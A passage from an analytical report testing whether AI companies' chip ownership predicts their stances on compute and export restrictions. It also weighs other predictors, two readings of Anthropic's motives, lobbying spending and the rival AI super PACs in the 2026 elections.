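Leaving out Nvidia, which sells chips, and Oracle, which has only one known position, there are seven firms to rank by chips owned. Anthropic is the only consistent supporter among them, and it ties with OpenAI for the fewest chips. If chips had no influence on positions, the consistent supporter would be equally likely to be any of the seven firms, so the chance of it being one of the two with the fewest chips would be 2 ÷ 7, or 29%.

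If the result had gone the other way, with Google as the only supporter, it would also have been weak evidence that the richest firm tends to want restrictions, because it would have happened by chance one time in seven. Researchers usually call a pattern significant only if the probability of it occurring by chance is no more than one in 20, and a single consistent supporter could not meet that standard in a group of fewer than 20 firms.

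A test that uses every firm's positions does a little better. Count support as +1, mixed as 0 and opposition as −1, and average each firm's known positions:

| Firm | Support | Mixed | Oppose | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1 | 0 | 3 | −0.50 |
| Microsoft | 1 | 1 | 2 | −0.25 |
| Amazon | 1 | 0 | 2 | −0.33 |
| Meta | 0 | 0 | 3 | −1.00 |
| SpaceXAI | 2 | 0 | 1 | +0.33 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 1 | 2 | −0.25 |
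| Anthropic | 5 | 2 | 0 | +0.71 |

The seven firms form 21 pairs. Two pairs can't be ranked, because OpenAI and Anthropic tie on chips and OpenAI and Microsoft tie on support. In the remaining 19, the firm with more chips was more supportive of compute restrictions in five and less supportive in 14.

This is the reverse of what the claim about compute-rich firms predicts. But shuffling the seven averages at random among the firms would produce a result at least as unfavourable to the claim about 11% of the time, so luck remains a reasonable explanation. The result also depends on a few choices:

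| Version of the test | Pairs against the claim | Pairs for it |
|---|---|---|
| All seven disputes | 14 | 5 |
| Without open weights, which do not ration chips | 12 | 5 |
| Four chip-export disputes merged into one | 15 | 4 |
| Unknown positions scored as neutral | 13 | 4 |
| Trade letter on the 2026 chip bills counted | 14 | 5 |
| Without Anthropic | 9 | 5 |
| Without Anthropic and SpaceXAI | 5 | 4 |
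| Five labs ranked by chips used | 5 | 5 |

The result depends heavily on which firms are included, but barely on how the disputes are scored. The pattern disappears without Anthropic and SpaceXAI, and ranking the labs by the chips they use gives an exact tie. The test therefore provides no evidence that large owners favour restrictions, and only weak evidence that they oppose them.

### Related disputes, silence and trade letters

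Four of the seven disputes concern chip exports, and a company that fears Chinese AI will probably take the same position in all four. Anthropic's four scores on exports are therefore closer to one opinion counted four times than to four independent pieces of evidence.

The firms are not independent either, because some own stakes in others. Random shuffling treats them as independent, so it probably overstates how much the data can show.

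A bigger problem is that the hyperscalers have no known position in 20 of their 35 cells. If they secretly supported the restriction in all 20, their support would rise to 23 of 35 and the claim would look correct, whereas if they secretly opposed it in all 20, they would have supported it in only three of 35. Neither extreme is likely, but a company with much to lose by offending the White House or Nvidia has good reason to keep quiet. The missing positions may therefore differ systematically from the known ones, and scoring them as neutral does not solve this.

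Trade-association letters could fill some of the gaps. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon are members of ITI, the association that asked Congress to drop the 2026 chip bills. Recording all four as opponents makes each look more hostile to restrictions but doesn't change their order, so the pair count stays at 14 to five.

Applied mechanically, the same method would also have misclassified Anthropic's position on the 2026 bills and listed Microsoft and Amazon as both supporting and opposing the GAIN AI Act. The Future of Life Institute does count such letters, and it recorded Google and Meta as opponents of New York's RAISE Act based on opposition from groups such as Tech:NYC and the Computer and Communications Industry Association. This is defensible for Meta, which co-founded both Tech:NYC and the AI Alliance, another opponent, but weaker for Google, for which the institute's sheet cites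 only "industry groups with ties" to its AI lab.

### Six ways to predict a firm's position

Chip ownership has to compete with other explanations. The next table gives the dispute that each explains best and one where it fails.

| Predictor | Explains best | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Chips owned | GAIN AI Act: two of the three largest owners backed it | SB 1047: the four largest owners opposed it |
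| Chips planned | GAIN AI Act: its supporters were all large buyers | Diffusion Rule: OpenAI and Google also needed more chips but opposed the caps |
| Sales to the restricted market | Chip sales to China: Nvidia had Chinese customers and Anthropic did not | 2026 chip bills: Nvidia changed its position while its business stayed much the same |
| Closed or open models | Open weights: the three main sellers of closed models missed the first letter | SB 1047: OpenAI and Google opposed it alongside Meta |
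| Founders' beliefs about AI risk | SB 1047: Musk and Anthropic leaned towards a law that would have bound them | GAIN AI Act: Microsoft and Amazon backed it without citing such fears |
| Political pressure | 2026 chip bills: Nvidia gave ground after its chief executive's scandal | Chip sales to China: Anthropic opposed sales that the president had approved |

Planned purchases cannot explain why the firms disagree, because almost every firm in the table expects to buy or rent far more compute than it has. If planned purchases determined positions, nearly all the firms would want cheaper chips at home and therefore support limits on exports.

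In the four disputes over exports, the threat of lost sales predicts firms' positions much better than holdings do. Google, Microsoft and Oracle stood to lose foreign cloud business under the Diffusion Rule, and Nvidia stood to lose customers in all four disputes. Of these seven positions, five were against the restriction and two were mixed. The other seven positions came from firms whose sales were not directly at risk: Anthropic four times, OpenAI once, and Microsoft and Amazon on the GAIN AI Act. Six of these were in favour and OpenAI's was mixed.

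The separation is almost perfect, but a good dividing line is easy to find once the positions are known, and two firms account for eight of the 14 positions. Lost sales also cannot explain the disputes over training and open models, because no foreign market was at stake when Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047. Meta's open weights are a good explanation for its opposition. For OpenAI and Google, the plainest explanation is that the bill would have imposed costs and liability on them, which most companies resist whatever assets they own.

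OpenAI and Anthropic had such similar commercial interests that founders' beliefs are the only predictor that separates the two companies over the Diffusion Rule. These beliefs are also the hardest predictor to measure, because the best evidence of them is usually founders' public statements, which are what the predictor is supposed to explain.

Views that a founder expressed before having a commercial stake, such as when Musk signed the pause letter while xAI had little compute, are more useful than later statements, which can be misleading. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI made reassuring statements about safety that did not match their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. Sam Altman, for example, wanted to slow down in September 2026, but OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier. He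 may have changed his mind as AI became more dangerous, or he may find it easier to support a general aim than a particular law.

Political pressure explains the timing of a firm's statements better than the position it takes. Nvidia accepted limits just before its hearings in Congress, and several firms praised President Trump in their 2025 comments. But Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon supported measures that the White House was trying to stop.

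### Two readings of Anthropic

Because Anthropic supplies so many of the supporting scores, the explanation for its behaviour matters more than that for any other firm.

Anthropic's consistency is the first reason to think its position is sincere. It has wanted strict export controls since before it had chips of its own, and it left a trade association over them. It also opposed the federal override of state laws that Google, Meta and OpenAI wanted, though a company seeking convenient rules would normally prefer one federal law to many state ones. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic also refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract over it. That dispute shows Anthropic giving up revenue for a stated principle, although it concerned surveillance and autonomous weapons and so isn't direct evidence about compute.

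On the commercial reading, Anthropic supports restrictions when other companies bear the cost, as with limits on chip sales to China. It has been less firm about promises that bind only itself. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger limits. Some of the four tied their pledges to what competitors did. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed an option to slow or pause, but only if well-funded companies in several countries stopped together under terms everyone could verify.

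A company could also hold these positions sincerely. Anthropic, for example, may believe that if it paused alone, a less careful company would overtake it and no one would be safer, but a self-interested company would give the same reason for not pausing.

Anthropic's long record of supporting chip export limits does little to show whether it is sincere or self-interested, as a calculation with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a sincere Anthropic would support a chip limit 95% of the time and a self-interested one 90% of the time. One supporting statement would then favour sincerity by 1.06 to 1 (95 ÷ 90). Four independent statements would favour it by 1.24 to 1, enough to raise an observer's confidence in Anthropic's sincerity from 50% to 55%. If Anthropic instead supported a costly rule that a sincere company would accept half the time and a self-interested one a tenth of the time,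 that single decision would favour sincerity by five to one and raise the same observer's confidence from 50% to 83%.

The most useful evidence would therefore come from Anthropic's position on a restriction that hurts it more than its rivals. It may soon face one, since it is acquiring its own chips and any limit on how many it could place abroad would affect it. Its position on a slowdown would be informative if it still supported one after falling behind, because the slowdown would then protect a rival's lead.

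Anthropic's private requests to lawmakers on the GAIN AI Act or the 2026 bills would also help, because they could show whether it wanted better terms for itself than for other American buyers. Its letters on SB 1047 are already public and include requests that would have spared smaller companies. If the US government barred Chinese models from the American market, Anthropic would have less commercial reason to limit China's chips but the same security reason. Losing interest in the limits at that point would suggest that its motive was commercial.

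### Lobbying budgets

Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, and Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Issue One's *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than $226,000 per day* has the latest detailed comparison, which covers federal lobbying on all subjects, not only AI, in the second quarter of 2026.

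| Firm | Federal lobbying, April to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | about $3 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |

The firms with the most chips spend the most on lobbying, but they are also the largest companies and have the most business in Washington. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta kept its lobbying spending at $5.9 million in the third quarter. The hyperscalers had the means to campaign for compute restrictions, but the record contains only one such campaign, for the GAIN AI Act.

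Anthropic's lobbying spending fits its public position. The company spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and export controls were among its main lobbying subjects in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Nothing in the record suggests that Anthropic argued for weaker controls in private.

*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), puts the combined third-quarter lobbying spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million. That was up 23% from the previous quarter, which implies about $6.1 million for April to June. Issue One's figures for the same three companies add up to $4.4 million. The two groups evidently count differently, so their figures should not be compared with each other. By POGO's count, the three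 companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

### The rival political committees

Election money gives a clearer view of sides. A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which favours light regulation, started in August 2025. By the end of March 2026 it had raised $75.5 million, and Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* lists where nearly all of it came from:

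| Donor | Sum |
|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen, Andreessen Horowitz | $25 million |
| Ben Horowitz, Andreessen Horowitz | $25 million |
| Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI | $12.5 million |
| Anna Brockman, his wife | $12.5 million |
| Perplexity, an AI search company | $100,000 |

The group said in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

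Its main opponent is Public First, a network that wants stricter rules. The network's non-profit arm, Public First Action, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, including $20 million from Anthropic (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic gave another $20 million in July (Anthropic, 2026). Dario Amodei personally gave the network $1 million (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026). Anthropic executives and employees also supplied much of the $3.4 million that one of the network's super PACs raised in the second quarter (Axios, *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, 2026).

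Public First Action, which supports AI regulation, had $100 million, though Leading the Future, on the other side, had more. An advocate of AI regulation was therefore wrong to tell POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

No hyperscaler is among Leading the Future's main donors. The best-known AI companies connected with the two networks are OpenAI, through Brockman's personal gifts, and Anthropic. Both companies rent compute, so owning it cannot explain why money linked to them went to opposite sides. Brockman's gifts also seem inconsistent with OpenAI's call in September 2026 for mandatory safety rules, though a president's donations are not company policy.

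Anthropic's own gifts come with the condition that Public First Action not use them to influence elections, but they may free other donors' money for campaigns. Anthropic's influence on elections is therefore smaller than $40 million suggests, but probably larger than zero.

According to Sledge, the two networks spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, $21.3 million (42%) of it on one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores sponsored New York's RAISE Act, so the most expensive contest involved a law with a training threshold. Both networks then became more cautious. By late October, only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to closely contested general election races, which Sledge attributes to the public's growing dislike of AI. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans they backed lost anyway.

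Chip exports played a smaller part. A super PAC affiliated with Public First ran ads promoting Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska for his support of keeping AI chips from China, according to The Spokesman-Review. Ricketts won, but there was so much other spending that the result is a poor measure of whether voters cared about chips. The cryptocurrency industry spent almost $13.5 million against his opponent, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026).
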